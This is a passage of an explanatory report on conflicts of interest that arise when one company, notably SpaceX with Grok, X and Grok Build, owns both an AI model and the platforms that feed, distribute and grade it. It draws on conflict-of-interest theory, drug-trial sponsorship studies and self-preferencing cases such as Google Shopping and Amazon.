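# Conflicts of interest when one company owns an AI model and the platform that grades its outputs

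## Companies that own both an AI model and a platform

A language model is a computer program that writes text or code in reply to what a person types. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, makes the Grok models, OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Meta and Anthropic make others. Several of these companies also run platforms, which are services where many people post, search, buy or work. A platform's operator decides what users see and what the service records. SpaceX runs the social network X (formerly Twitter) and a programming tool, Grok Build (formerly Cursor). Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and Google runs Google Search and YouTube.

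An integrated owner is a company that controls both an AI model and a platform that distributes the model, supplies it with data or grades its outputs. A platform operator constantly decides which product appears first, whose posts spread and which user reactions count. An integrated owner makes those decisions about both its own model and its rivals' models. It has a conflict of interest when it has a duty to decide fairly but gains from deciding one way. Where such conflicts can arise depends on how a company makes a model and at which points a platform can help.

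### How a company makes a language model

To train a language model, engineers first gather a very large amount of text from web pages, books, computer code and social media posts. Software then splits the text into tokens, units about the size of a short word. The model is a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX forecasts Grok models with several trillion parameters.

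The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is zero when p is 100%, about 0.69 when p is 50%, and about 4.6 when p is 1%. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, and it has picked up the facts, habits and mistakes in the text the engineers chose.

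Developers use reinforcement learning to further train a program that continues text so that it becomes a useful assistant. The model writes several answers to the same request, the answers are scored, and the software changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from a program that runs the code the model wrote to see whether it works, from paid raters, or from ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up button, ask the same question again in annoyance, or keep the model's code. A feedback signal is a record of how users react to a model's output that a developer uses to train or choose the model.

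People cannot rate every answer, so developers often train a second model to predict their ratings. This reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, training fits the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, which moves it towards whatever people rewarded, whether or not the developer intended it.

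A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark scores or user votes. SpaceX, for example, tells investors that Grok reached the level of the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts wrote and checked, within two years of Grok's first release. Developers use such scores privately to decide which version to release and publicly to win customers.

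After releasing a model, a company can use people's conversations with it to build the next version, and people make choices at each stage of this cycle. SpaceX itself writes that "the values, objectives, and design choices of their creators" shape leading models and affect their accuracy.

### What a platform can do for a model

A platform can do four things for a model: supply data, return feedback signals, distribute the model, and grade it in public.

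An AI developer can use a platform's posts in two ways. It can train a model on them, which permanently affects the model's parameters, and it can let the finished model search the newest posts while writing an answer. A rival that loses access to the platform keeps what its model has already learned from old posts but immediately loses the ability to search new ones. SpaceX describes both uses of X, as a data set for training and as a source of "real-time context".

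Feedback records which of the model's own outputs people accepted, whereas data such as posts provides examples of what people write. The quality of feedback varies by platform. A programming tool can record whether a suggested change worked and whether the programmer kept it. A social network mostly records engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. People like and reply to posts for many reasons besides accuracy.

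Distribution means putting the model in products people already use. A button inside an app with hundreds of millions of users saves a developer the cost of acquiring those users one at a time. Being the default option in a menu can also matter, even when the menu includes every rival's model.

A platform's operator can grade AI models formally by running a benchmark and publishing the scores. It can also host informal grading, in which users discuss a model and form opinions of it. The operator's ranking software then determines how many of those users see a post about the model's latest mistake.

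The four roles reinforce one another. Wider distribution brings more users, more users produce more feedback, and better feedback can improve the model. This is also the ordinary business case for joint ownership, and it is not improper in itself, since users may get a better product. A company without a platform can still buy data and pay raters. But the operator that benefits from this loop also controls the places where outsiders would check whether the product deserves its success.

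### How SpaceX came to own Grok, X and Cursor

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for about $44 billion and later renamed it X. In 2023 he founded a separate company, xAI, which released the first Grok model that November and put its chatbot inside the X app the same year. Grok was therefore available on X well before one company owned both. Musk's control of both firms was enough to join them in practice. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Elon Musk is building an AI giant — and Tesla will be central* that they were already sharing staff and resources.

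xAI formally merged with X on 28 March 2025, buying it in exchange for shares. The deal valued X at $45 billion and xAI at $80 billion. Musk announced that it would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent", a list that includes two of the platform roles. The valuations deserve some caution because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. Albergotti also quoted Mike Isaac of *The New York Times*, who thought that eager investors had more or less made the numbers up.

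Davies, in *What's behind the merger of X and Elon Musk's xAI*, reported that observers largely saw the merger as a financial move to tie X's flat revenue to the AI boom. That is consistent with figures in Social Media Today, which show X's advertising sales falling from roughly $4 billion in 2022 to $1.8 billion in 2025. The financial and strategic explanations are compatible, and an owner that merged mainly for money still controls both the model and the platform.

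SpaceX acquired xAI, which owned X, on 2 February 2026. Mogensen's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* reported that the combined company was valued at $1.25 trillion. The AI business was financially much weaker than the rest of SpaceX. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX reports a 2025 operating loss of about $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion for the segment that contains Grok, X and their data centres.

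SpaceX's purchase of Cursor began as an option. Cursor, the trading name of the San Francisco company Anysphere, made a code editor in which programmers hand work to AI models from several developers. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and gained the right to buy it for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. If SpaceX had decided not to buy, it would have owed $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. Cursor (2026) announced the completed sale on 14 August. Two days earlier the partners had released Grok 4.6, which Cursor presented as an early look at what they could build together, so their joint work on models began before the sale closed.

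On 30 November 2026, SpaceX renamed the editor Cursor to Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and make changes without step-by-step instructions. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) adds that the new name covers SpaceX's terminal tool, which programmers use by typing commands. That tool now runs models from Anthropic and Google and several whose parameters are free to download. OpenAI's models remain available for now, although OpenAI had planned to withdraw them on 12 November.

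Musk has final control over all of this. According to the prospectus, he will hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, enough to choose the whole board. SpaceX also intends to use exemptions that Nasdaq grants to companies with a controlling shareholder.

### What SpaceX tells investors about Grok and X

The prospectus presents the dealings between Grok and X as a selling point. SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. X gives Grok "proprietary access" to a stream of about 350 million posts a day, with unspecified limits for certain content. Grok improves X's recommendations and personalisation, which SpaceX expects to increase engagement, and the company plans to earn more from X as a result. In a caption, SpaceX states that Grok holds "Front and Center Real Estate" on X. Paying subscribers to X also get priority when they use Grok.

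The 350 million daily posts, as SpaceX defines them, include replies, reposts and Grok's interactions with users, and may include AI-generated posts. Some of the posts fed to Grok may therefore be Grok's own writing. The share of original human posts is unknown. According to Social Media Today, only 100 million of the 500 million daily posts that X reported in 2023 were original.

SpaceX also argues that live access to X makes Grok more truthful by grounding its answers in current knowledge and a range of opinions. That is plausible for breaking news, but accuracy in general depends on the posts. Davies cites a study that found a 50% rise in hate speech on X during Musk's first eight months as owner. The study measured posts rather than Grok's answers, so it gives a reason to doubt SpaceX's argument but doesn't refute it. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels,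 raised a different concern with Davies. One person now owns both the platform where people speak and the model that generates replies to them. Penfrat called this "a huge censorship opportunity", which is a claim about what the owner could do rather than evidence that it has happened.

User numbers give some idea of how much placement on X helps Grok. In March 2026, X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, counting people who use both only once. About 117 million of them, or 21%, used Grok's AI features, so most people who could see the button did not use it. But the number of Grok users had grown by almost a third in three months, from 89 million, while the combined total grew by about 6%. Better placement, a better model or more advertising could explain that growth, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

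SpaceX says it expects "engagement feedback" from X to make advertisements more relevant. In its original filing of May 2026, SpaceX wrote that the prompts, repeated attempts and design decisions of Cursor's users would help train its models, including Grok, and that Cursor would bring those models to more programmers.

The prospectus also contains a warning headed "Conflicts of interest", but it covers conflicts between Musk and his other companies, such as the carmaker Tesla, and SpaceX and its shareholders. The harm SpaceX warns of there is a lower share price. Grok and X now belong to the same company, so preferential treatment between them costs those shareholders nothing and may well profit them. Users, advertisers and rival developers are the ones with a reason to object.

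The merger also makes such favours harder to value. SpaceX has recast its past accounts to include xAI and X, and consolidated accounts cancel out payments between companies in the same group. An outsider cannot work out from those totals what xAI would have to pay for X's posts, or for Grok's place in the app, if xAI and X were unrelated companies.

### Other companies that combine the roles

SpaceX is the clearest case but not the only one. An entry in the table below means only that the company controls the channel, not that it has misused the channel or uses every signal listed for training.

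| Company | Supply data | Return feedback signals | Distribute the model | Grade it in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Posts on X; code and prompts in Grok Build | Likes and replies on X; edits that programmers keep or reject | Grok button in X; model menu in Grok Build | Discussion on X; Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench |
| Meta | Posts on Facebook and Instagram | Reactions to its assistant, Meta AI | Meta AI inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Discussion on Facebook and Threads |
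| Google | YouTube videos; web searches | Ratings in the Gemini app; clicks in Search | Search; Android phones | App ratings in the Google Play store |
| OpenAI | Conversations in ChatGPT | Ratings of ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT | No comparable public forum |

Davies reported in 2025 that Meta was already training its Llama model on Facebook and Instagram data, including users' posts. Google has the broadest reach of the four, and its app store shows users' ratings of Gemini next to those of competing chatbots. OpenAI fits the pattern less well. ChatGPT counts as a platform because people search, shop and work in it, but they do so mostly in private, and OpenAI does not offer rivals' models there. OpenAI also publishes its own benchmarks, but any developer can do that without owning a platform.

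Rivals depend more closely on SpaceX than on the other three companies. Anthropic's models compete with Grok inside Grok Build, where SpaceX controls the menu of models. Anthropic also rents computing power in SpaceX's data centres for $1.25 billion a month under their May 2026 agreement. SpaceX disclosed that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

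## What counts as a conflict of interest

"Conflict of interest" is a fairly recent term. In *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, Davis and Johnston (2009) date its first use by a court in roughly today's sense to 1949, and they found no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for it before 1971. Much of the careful thinking about it comes from medicine and accounting, where a doctor may profit from a prescription and an auditor depends on fees from the company being audited.

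### Interests, judgement and trust

In an influential 1993 definition, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the job, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, usually money. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) adds that most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts people more.

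In the encyclopedia entry *Conflict of Interest*, the philosopher Michael Davis says that a person or company has a conflict if someone relies on it to exercise judgement on their behalf and it has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. Judgement here means making a decision on which two competent people can differ without either being obviously wrong, so reading a gauge doesn't qualify. In a test of coding models, counting how many programs run correctly is close to reading a gauge, but deciding which 500 tasks represent real programming takes judgement.

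Davis's definition also requires that someone be entitled to rely on the decision maker, which excludes a good deal of what an integrated owner does for its own model. Few people would take the Grok button in X as a verdict that Grok is the best model. According to Davis, the duty depends on what people ordinarily expect, what the decision maker invites them to expect, and what contracts, laws and professional codes require. A company invites people to rely on it when it publishes a ranking of AI models, offers to pick the best model for each task, or tells users that its feed shows the most relevant posts. SpaceX could fairly reply that it never promised to be neutral about where it puts a button, but that reply would not work for a published score.

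### Bias, error, fraud and monopoly power

Suppose a company publishes a coding benchmark that ranks its own model first when the model is really third. The cause could be an honest error, such as a mistyped scoring rule, which could as easily have hurt the company's model. It could also be bias, if the engineers wrote most of the tasks in the programming language they know best and that language happens to suit their model. Bias doesn't require a financial stake, since a university team with nothing to sell could make the same choice. If the staff knew the ranking was false and published it anyway, they committed fraud.

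The company had a conflict of interest before anyone wrote a task, because it had committed to ranking models fairly while selling one of them. Thompson distinguishes this conflict from what happens if the stake distorts a decision, which is a different offence, such as negligence, abuse of power or scientific misconduct.

Monopoly power is the ability to raise prices or shut out competitors without losing much business. A company can have a conflict of interest without it, as a small review site does when it sells one of the products it reviews. The owner of the only power line into a town has a monopoly but may not judge anyone's products. The two problems make each other worse, since users who distrust a grader can punish it only if they have an alternative.

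A company can also have two duties that conflict. X might owe its users privacy and also owe outside researchers the data they need to check its ranking software. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls this a conflict of obligation. Neither duty is a secondary interest, so removing a financial stake would not resolve the conflict.

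### Why fair judgements do not remove the conflict

On Thompson's account, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, so an owner can have one even if every grade it has published so far was accurate. The term describes a risk, which people infer from how others have behaved in similar positions. E. Haavi Morreim writes that "to be tempted is not necessarily to succumb" in an entry on health care, also titled *Conflict of Interest*.

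Morreim also cites a study in which doctors who owned X-ray equipment ordered X-rays four times as often as doctors who sent patients to independent radiologists. Some of that gap may have an innocent cause, because a doctor who expects to order many X-rays has more reason to buy a machine. Some owners may have ordered only the X-rays their patients needed. But a patient could not tell whether their own doctor was one of them, and neither the doctor's sincerity nor a good record would settle the question.

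Thompson argues that judging the decisions themselves is not enough, because many of the people who rely on a decision can't assess it, and experts who can may do so only after the damage is done. Motives are even harder to establish, partly because decision makers are not always aware of their own. The National Academies add that many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. Choosing test tasks for an AI model involves many such calls.

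Having a conflict of interest is not wrong in itself. Davis argues that it is wrong to ignore the conflict or to let people rely on a judgement without knowing about it. Disclosing the conflict ends the deception, but the judgement is still less reliable than it would be without the conflict.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely the stake is to sway a decision and how much harm would follow. A large gain, a long and close relationship and wide discretion all make influence more likely. The harm is greater when the decision affects many people and nobody independent reviews it. Common ownership meets several of these conditions, since the relationship is permanent and the company keeps the whole gain. Even so, some of the company's measurements are less suspect than others. Software that counts working programs leaves far less discretion than software that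 ranks posts for hundreds of millions of people.

### The argument from common ownership

The argument against relying on an integrated owner's grades for its own model runs as follows:

1. The owner gains when its model gets a favourable grade.
2. The owner can influence the grade.
3. Outsiders cannot easily check the grade.
4. Therefore the grade deserves less trust than the same grade from someone with no stake.

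A conflict of interest makes a grade less trustworthy, but the grade may still be correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose you think a model has a 25% chance of being the best of its kind. A sound test would rank it first 90% of the time if it is the best and 10% of the time if it isn't, so a first place would raise that chance to 75%. If the grader's stake increases the rate of false first places from 10% to 40%, a first place raises the chance to only 43%. A result that goes against the grader's interest isn't weakened in this way, as when Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, ranked rival models first.

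The owner of a grading platform can gain from publishing flattering grades for its own model, even though its engineers need accurate ones. A company that misjudged its model's weaknesses would not fix them, and would eventually lose customers to companies that had fixed theirs. This is a good reason to expect honest testing inside the company, but it protects outsiders much less, because the owner can run ten accurate tests, use all ten to improve the model and publish only the three in which the model did best.

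The owner's influence over a grade depends on how the grade is produced. When a program does the scoring, nobody can adjust an individual score, but people still choose the tasks, the settings, the version of each rival's model and the publication date. Of the claims behind the conflict-of-interest argument, the one most likely to be false is that outsiders can't check the grades. If the owner publishes its tasks and anyone can run the models, a sceptic can repeat the whole test, so the argument has little force against that particular score. It remains strong where the tasks are secret, or where the "grade" consists of which posts about a model users happened to see.

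An owner may misuse its influence over a grader even if being caught would lose the grader its users. The risk to reputation should restrain outside auditors especially strongly, because they have little to sell except credibility. But *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes two failures at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. One client, Waste Management, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures. Andersen then approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which later had to cut its reported profits by $650 million. Andersen's leaders had overruled recommendations on Enron from an internal group responsible for holding the firm's auditors to high standards.

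Moore and colleagues give two reasons why reputation offered so little protection. The penalties were distant and uncertain while the fees were immediate, and an individual auditor's career could depend on keeping one client happy, regardless of what was best for the firm. Unlike an auditor, an integrated owner earns most of its money from things other than grading, so it would lose less money if it lost its credibility as a grader, unless the scandal also drove customers away from its model.

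### When distortion pays

Let G be what a grader gains by distorting a grade, L what it loses if someone exposes the distortion, and p the probability of exposure. If G is greater than p × L, the grader benefits on average from distortion, and the threat of exposure is not enough to remove the incentive.

If G is $100 million, L is $500 million and p is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.1 × $500 million, or $50 million. An integrated owner keeps the whole gain, so it makes $50 million on average. An outside grader who gets none of the gain but faces the same possible loss would lose $50 million on average. The owner stops profiting when p reaches G/L, which is 0.2 here. If exposure also eliminated the gain, distortion would pay only when (1 − p) × G exceeded p × L, and the threshold would fall to about 0.17.

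In this model, a separately owned testing firm can also profit from distorting results. Suppose a small firm earns an extra $10 million for a flattering result and has only $80 million to lose. Its expected loss is $8 million, so distorting the result leaves it with an expected gain of $2 million.

The model treats p as fixed, but a small distortion is harder to detect than a blatant one, and an owner that also runs the place where users would discuss the cheating may be able to lower p. The model also treats the company as one person, but the manager who approves a misleading chart may collect a bonus this year and work elsewhere by the time the scandal breaks. People also don't always choose the option with the best average outcome. Moore and colleagues cite research in which people facing a sure loss preferred to gamble on a larger one, so an employee who would otherwise have to admit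 a past distortion may hide it even when the odds are bad.

A more basic limitation is that the calculation assumes that someone decides to cheat.

### Moral seduction

Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception among professionals. They use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures that slants people's conclusions without their noticing. People with a stake look for evidence that supports the answer they want and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject a client's accounts.

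The slant can grow from year to year. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. A year later the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes that the client will correct it. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are actively covering up.

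Something similar could happen to an AI benchmark without anyone lying. Engineers inspect the 40 tasks that their company's model failed and correctly delete ten that contain mistakes. But nobody inspects the tasks that only a rival's model failed, so the faulty ones stay in and the company's model rises in the ranking. A larger fine would not deter these engineers, because they believe they are improving the test, and investigators would not find an incriminating email. Moore and colleagues describe hearings in 2000 at which US financial regulators searched for that kind of proof of biased audits, while the accounting industry's lobbyists pointed out that nobody had found any.

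The evidence for unconscious bias is stronger in experiments than in real audits. In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, a tie to an interested party shifted people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests they believed what they said. For real audits, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether high consulting fees bias auditors, and that there is only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to fire its auditor lowers the quality of audits. Their critic Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk, but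 their reply doesn't establish how large the effect is.

### How much a stake changes the results of drug trials

Medicine has better measurements, because many companies pay for trials of their own drugs and most published trials name their funders. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

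Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their own results less often. Yet they looked no worse on most standard checks of method, so a reader who inspected only the methods would have missed the difference. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment.

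Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to show whether sponsorship mattered there. The pattern may not hold in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 studies of surgical research, only five of which found a link with sponsorship.

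A more serious problem is that these comparisons are mostly between different trials of different products. Companies may pay to test better drugs, or test them against weaker alternatives. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both, and removed those effects by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

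Oostrom found that across 509 published trials, a drug's measured advantage over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved. The figure rose to 83% when she compared only industry-funded trials, where different companies backed opposite sides. Patients, doses and trial length did not explain the gap. Most of it arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. This bears on the objection that an owner needs accurate measurements, because a drug company can learn the truth from sound trials and still leave the public with a distorted picture.

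The 49% figure is for psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants, so it doesn't apply directly to AI benchmarks. Selective publication could be easier in AI, because a drug company usually needs a journal to accept its results, while a company that owns both a model and the platform that grades it can publish the scores itself. But AI results may also be easier for outsiders to check. A programmer can try two models on the same task in an afternoon, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average.

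## Favouring the owner's model on the owner's platform

Self-preferencing means treating the platform owner's product better than a rival's for reasons other than merit. A search engine does this if it lists its owner's shopping service above a rival that users would have found more helpful. An AI platform does this if it sends a programmer's request to its owner's model when there is good reason to expect a rival's model to do better at the same cost.

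Ranking the better product first is not self-preferencing, even when the owner profits. If Grok solves more of a user's tasks than any other model at the same price, it is the correct pick for that user. Ordinary promotion, such as the Grok button in X, doesn't count either, because it doesn't present Grok as the best model. Such promotion can still hurt competition if rivals have no other good way to reach the same people.

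Bundling, which competition lawyers call tying, means supplying one product only together with another. In *Innovation or Infringement?*, an analysis of EU competition law, Todd Davies (2025) distinguishes tying from self-preferencing by whether rivals' products compete with the owner's on the platform. Meta would be tying if WhatsApp came with Meta AI and allowed no other assistants, and self-preferencing if WhatsApp offered several assistants but gave only Meta's a button on the home screen. In a tying case, a regulator must show that customers can't get the main product without the other one, whereas in a self-preferencing case it would probably have to show that the platform is a route to customers that rivals cannot replace.

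### How to test a ranking for favouritism

Researchers ask whether the owner's product gets a better position than its measured quality predicts. They collect many search results and fit an equation such as:

position = a + b × quality + c × owner

"Owner" is 1 for the platform's own products and 0 for everyone else's, and "quality" stands for measurements such as price, star rating and delivery time. Position 1 is the top of the page, so a negative c means the platform's products appear higher than comparable ones, by five places if c is −5.

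The test can find favouritism where there is none. Researchers usually lack the shop's data on how often customers return each product. If customers rarely return the shop's own products, those products may deserve a higher position than the equation predicts.

The test can also miss favouritism. A product that has spent years at the top of the page collects sales and reviews because of its position, and the equation then counts those reviews as evidence of quality. Products that the platform has removed don't appear in the data, so this kind of test could miss a rule like the old filter for "competitor" accounts in X's published code. Even a correct value of c measures unequal treatment rather than harm to users.

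AI models are easier to test than most products because a tester can run two of them on the same task. A platform can also assign a small share of real tasks to models at random, which shows how each model performs on work the platform would normally send to another model.

### Why a platform might choose the worse model

A router is software that decides which AI model answers a request. Suppose a company's programming tool has a router that chooses between the company's own model and a rival's. The company earns 4 cents per task when the router picks its own model and 1 cent when it picks the rival's. It also values each solved task at 20 cents, because satisfied users renew their subscriptions. If its own model solves a share s of tasks and the rival's solves a share r, the company expects 4 + 20s cents per task from its own model and 1 + 20r cents from the rival's. Its own model is worth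 more to it as long as r − s is less than 3/20, so the rival's model must solve over 15 percentage points more of the tasks before the company gains by routing to it.

If the rival's model solves 80% of tasks and the owner's model solves 70%, the tool's owner expects to earn 18 cents per task from its own model and 17 cents from the rival's. Over 1,000 tasks, the owner makes an extra $10 by choosing its own model, and users get 100 fewer solved tasks. If a solved task is worth $1 to a user, users lose $100.

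The 15-point gap depends on how much a solved task is worth to the tool's owner. If it were worth 60 cents, the owner would accept a gap of only 5 points. A solved task is worth more when users can easily switch to another tool, and less when they can't tell whether the model failed or the task was too hard.

An independent company with the same margins would make the same choice, so the example doesn't prove that ownership caused it. But an independent company pays a supplier for every model, while an integrated owner pays only the running costs of its own model and keeps the profit. This tends to widen the gap between the owner's margins on its own model and on rival models.

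The preprint *Expert Routing and Self-Preferencing on AI Platforms* (2026) separates the rival's price from the platform's bias. Each task in its model has a difficulty d between 0 and 1. The rival's AI beats the platform's by q + δd, where q is its lead on the easiest tasks and δ is how fast the lead grows with difficulty. The platform pays the rival a price w per task and gets a private benefit b from using its own AI. It therefore sends a task to the rival only when q + δd is at least w + b. Easy tasks stay with the platform's own AI, and b has the same effect on routing as a tax on the rival.

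The preprint also assumes that a rival improves by doing more work. If the rival receives a share D of the tasks in one period, its lead rises from q to q + λD in the next, where λ measures how much it learns from traffic. Suppose q = 0.1, δ = 0.5, w = 0.3 and λ = 0.2. A neutral platform, with b = 0, sends the rival 60% of tasks in the first period and 84% in the second. With b = 0.1, the shares are 40% and 56%, so the rival loses 20 percentage points in the first period and 28 in the second. This example holds the rival's price and initial quality fixed. When the rival can change both, it responds to bias by investing less in quality and charging less, and its profit still falls.

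In this model, even an unbiased platform that pays only the rival's running costs sends it too few tasks, because the platform ignores how much today's traffic would improve the rival later. The result depends heavily on λ, which the preprint assumes rather than measures. A company whose model answers requests inside someone else's tool may never find out whether the programmer kept the code. In that case, when the tool favours another model, the company loses revenue but little opportunity to learn.

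Decarolis and Li, in *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, model a dominant platform whose sellers also need a second service, such as payments or delivery, which the platform and its rivals both offer. The platform can profit from making rival services work less well, even when its own is worse, as long as it isn't too much worse. Doing so lets it charge more for its own service and win more customers for it, but the extra cost drives some sellers away. This is an exception to an older argument, associated with economists at the University of Chicago, that a dominant company has little reason to shut out a better product, since it can usually earn more by letting customers have it and charging for access.

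### When favouring the owner can help users

In *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), de Cornière and Taylor show that the effect of bias depends on how sellers make money. If a seller earns more by raising its price, its interests conflict with its customers', and it gives them a worse deal when it can count on favourable placement. But a service funded by advertising may earn more by improving its quality, because people then use it more. Favourable placement gives such a seller more reason to invest in quality, and users can end up better off. AI companies fit both descriptions, since they charge subscriptions and also spend heavily on improving models that they offer to everyone.

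Equal treatment can also raise prices, as Zou and Zhou (2023) found in a model of online shopping. Suppose two AI models each cost $1 per task to run, users value a task at $2, and switching away from the default model takes 60 cents' worth of effort. If the owner's model is always the default, the rival cuts its price to $1, so the owner can charge at most $1.60. If each model is the default for half the users, both can charge $2. Either company would have to charge less than $1.40 to attract the other's users, and earning under 40 cents on every task is less profitable than earning $1 on half of them.

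Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?*, find that banning a platform from selling its own products often hurts consumers, because those products compete with outside sellers' products and hold down their prices. In the paper's model, rules that stop the platform from steering customers to its own products and copying sellers' innovations produce better results than a ban.

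Rules against favouritism can also backfire. Google settled a French case in 2021 by promising to share auction data equally with rival tools that help websites sell advertising space. Decarolis and Li compared large French websites with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other sites used to estimate what would have happened without the settlement. After the June 2022 deadline, the French sites' revenue and number of advertisers fell markedly. Decarolis and Li think the settlement pushed websites towards tools that advertisers valued much less, while leaving in place Google's restrictions on the advertisers' side. They estimate that making rival tools less than 1% more valuable to advertisers would have offset the loss.

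### Google Shopping

In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google showed that service in a prominent box at or near the top of the page and exempted it from the demotions its ranking software applied to rivals. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four. The first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top result on page two received about 1%.

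People click on top results partly because those results are more relevant, so these percentages exaggerate the effect of position. The Commission therefore cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The result itself had not changed, so its position must have caused the drop.

After the conduct began, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany. Traffic to rival services fell suddenly after particular demotions, by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany. The general growth of online shopping could explain part of Google's gain, but not its rivals' sudden losses.

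Google argued that it had improved its search results. The EU's highest court held that conduct can be illegal even when it improves a product, if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. According to Todd Davies, Google employees had worried that their own service was "unlikely to appear high in the search results" if it had to compete there normally.

Other findings favoured Google. The US Federal Trade Commission closed its own inquiry into search bias in 2013 after concluding that Google had plausibly changed its results to improve them. In 2021 a lower EU court upheld the fine but struck out the finding that Google had also harmed competition between general search engines, because the European Commission had not shown this. Google lost its final appeal in 2024.

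Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its links. Publishers have complained to the British competition authority that readers get their news from the summaries and never visit the sites that reported it. Davies thinks the Google Shopping precedent fits this case less well because Google's shopping service was a separate product that Google could have ranked alongside its rivals, whereas an AI Overview is a feature of the search engine.

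### Amazon's search results

Amazon lists its own brands in the same search results as other companies' products. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches, the products they saw and each product's position. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features. The advantage was 30% to 60% of the prominence Amazon gives to sponsored products, whose sellers pay for their positions. The extension could not record everything Amazon knows about a product, so some of the advantage may reflect quality the researchers didn't see.

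Waldfogel (2024) found that Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher on average than others with similar basic characteristics. The advantage fell from about 30 places to 20 soon after the EU named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which bans designated companies from favouring their own products in rankings. The rankings of other major brands did not change. Amazon's products probably didn't get worse at that moment, which suggests that merit didn't explain all of the earlier advantage.

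Chen and Tsai (2024) compared how often Amazon recommended the same product alongside other purchases when Amazon had it in stock and when only outside sellers did. Amazon recommended it less often when only outside sellers had it. Hidden differences in product quality can't explain this gap, but Amazon may have delivered the product faster or more reliably than the outside sellers did.

Some evidence is more favourable to Amazon. Decarolis and Li report that Lee and Musolff (2021) found that Amazon's recommendations respond to price and may leave shoppers better off. A ranking that favours its owner's products can therefore still save customers money.

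### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

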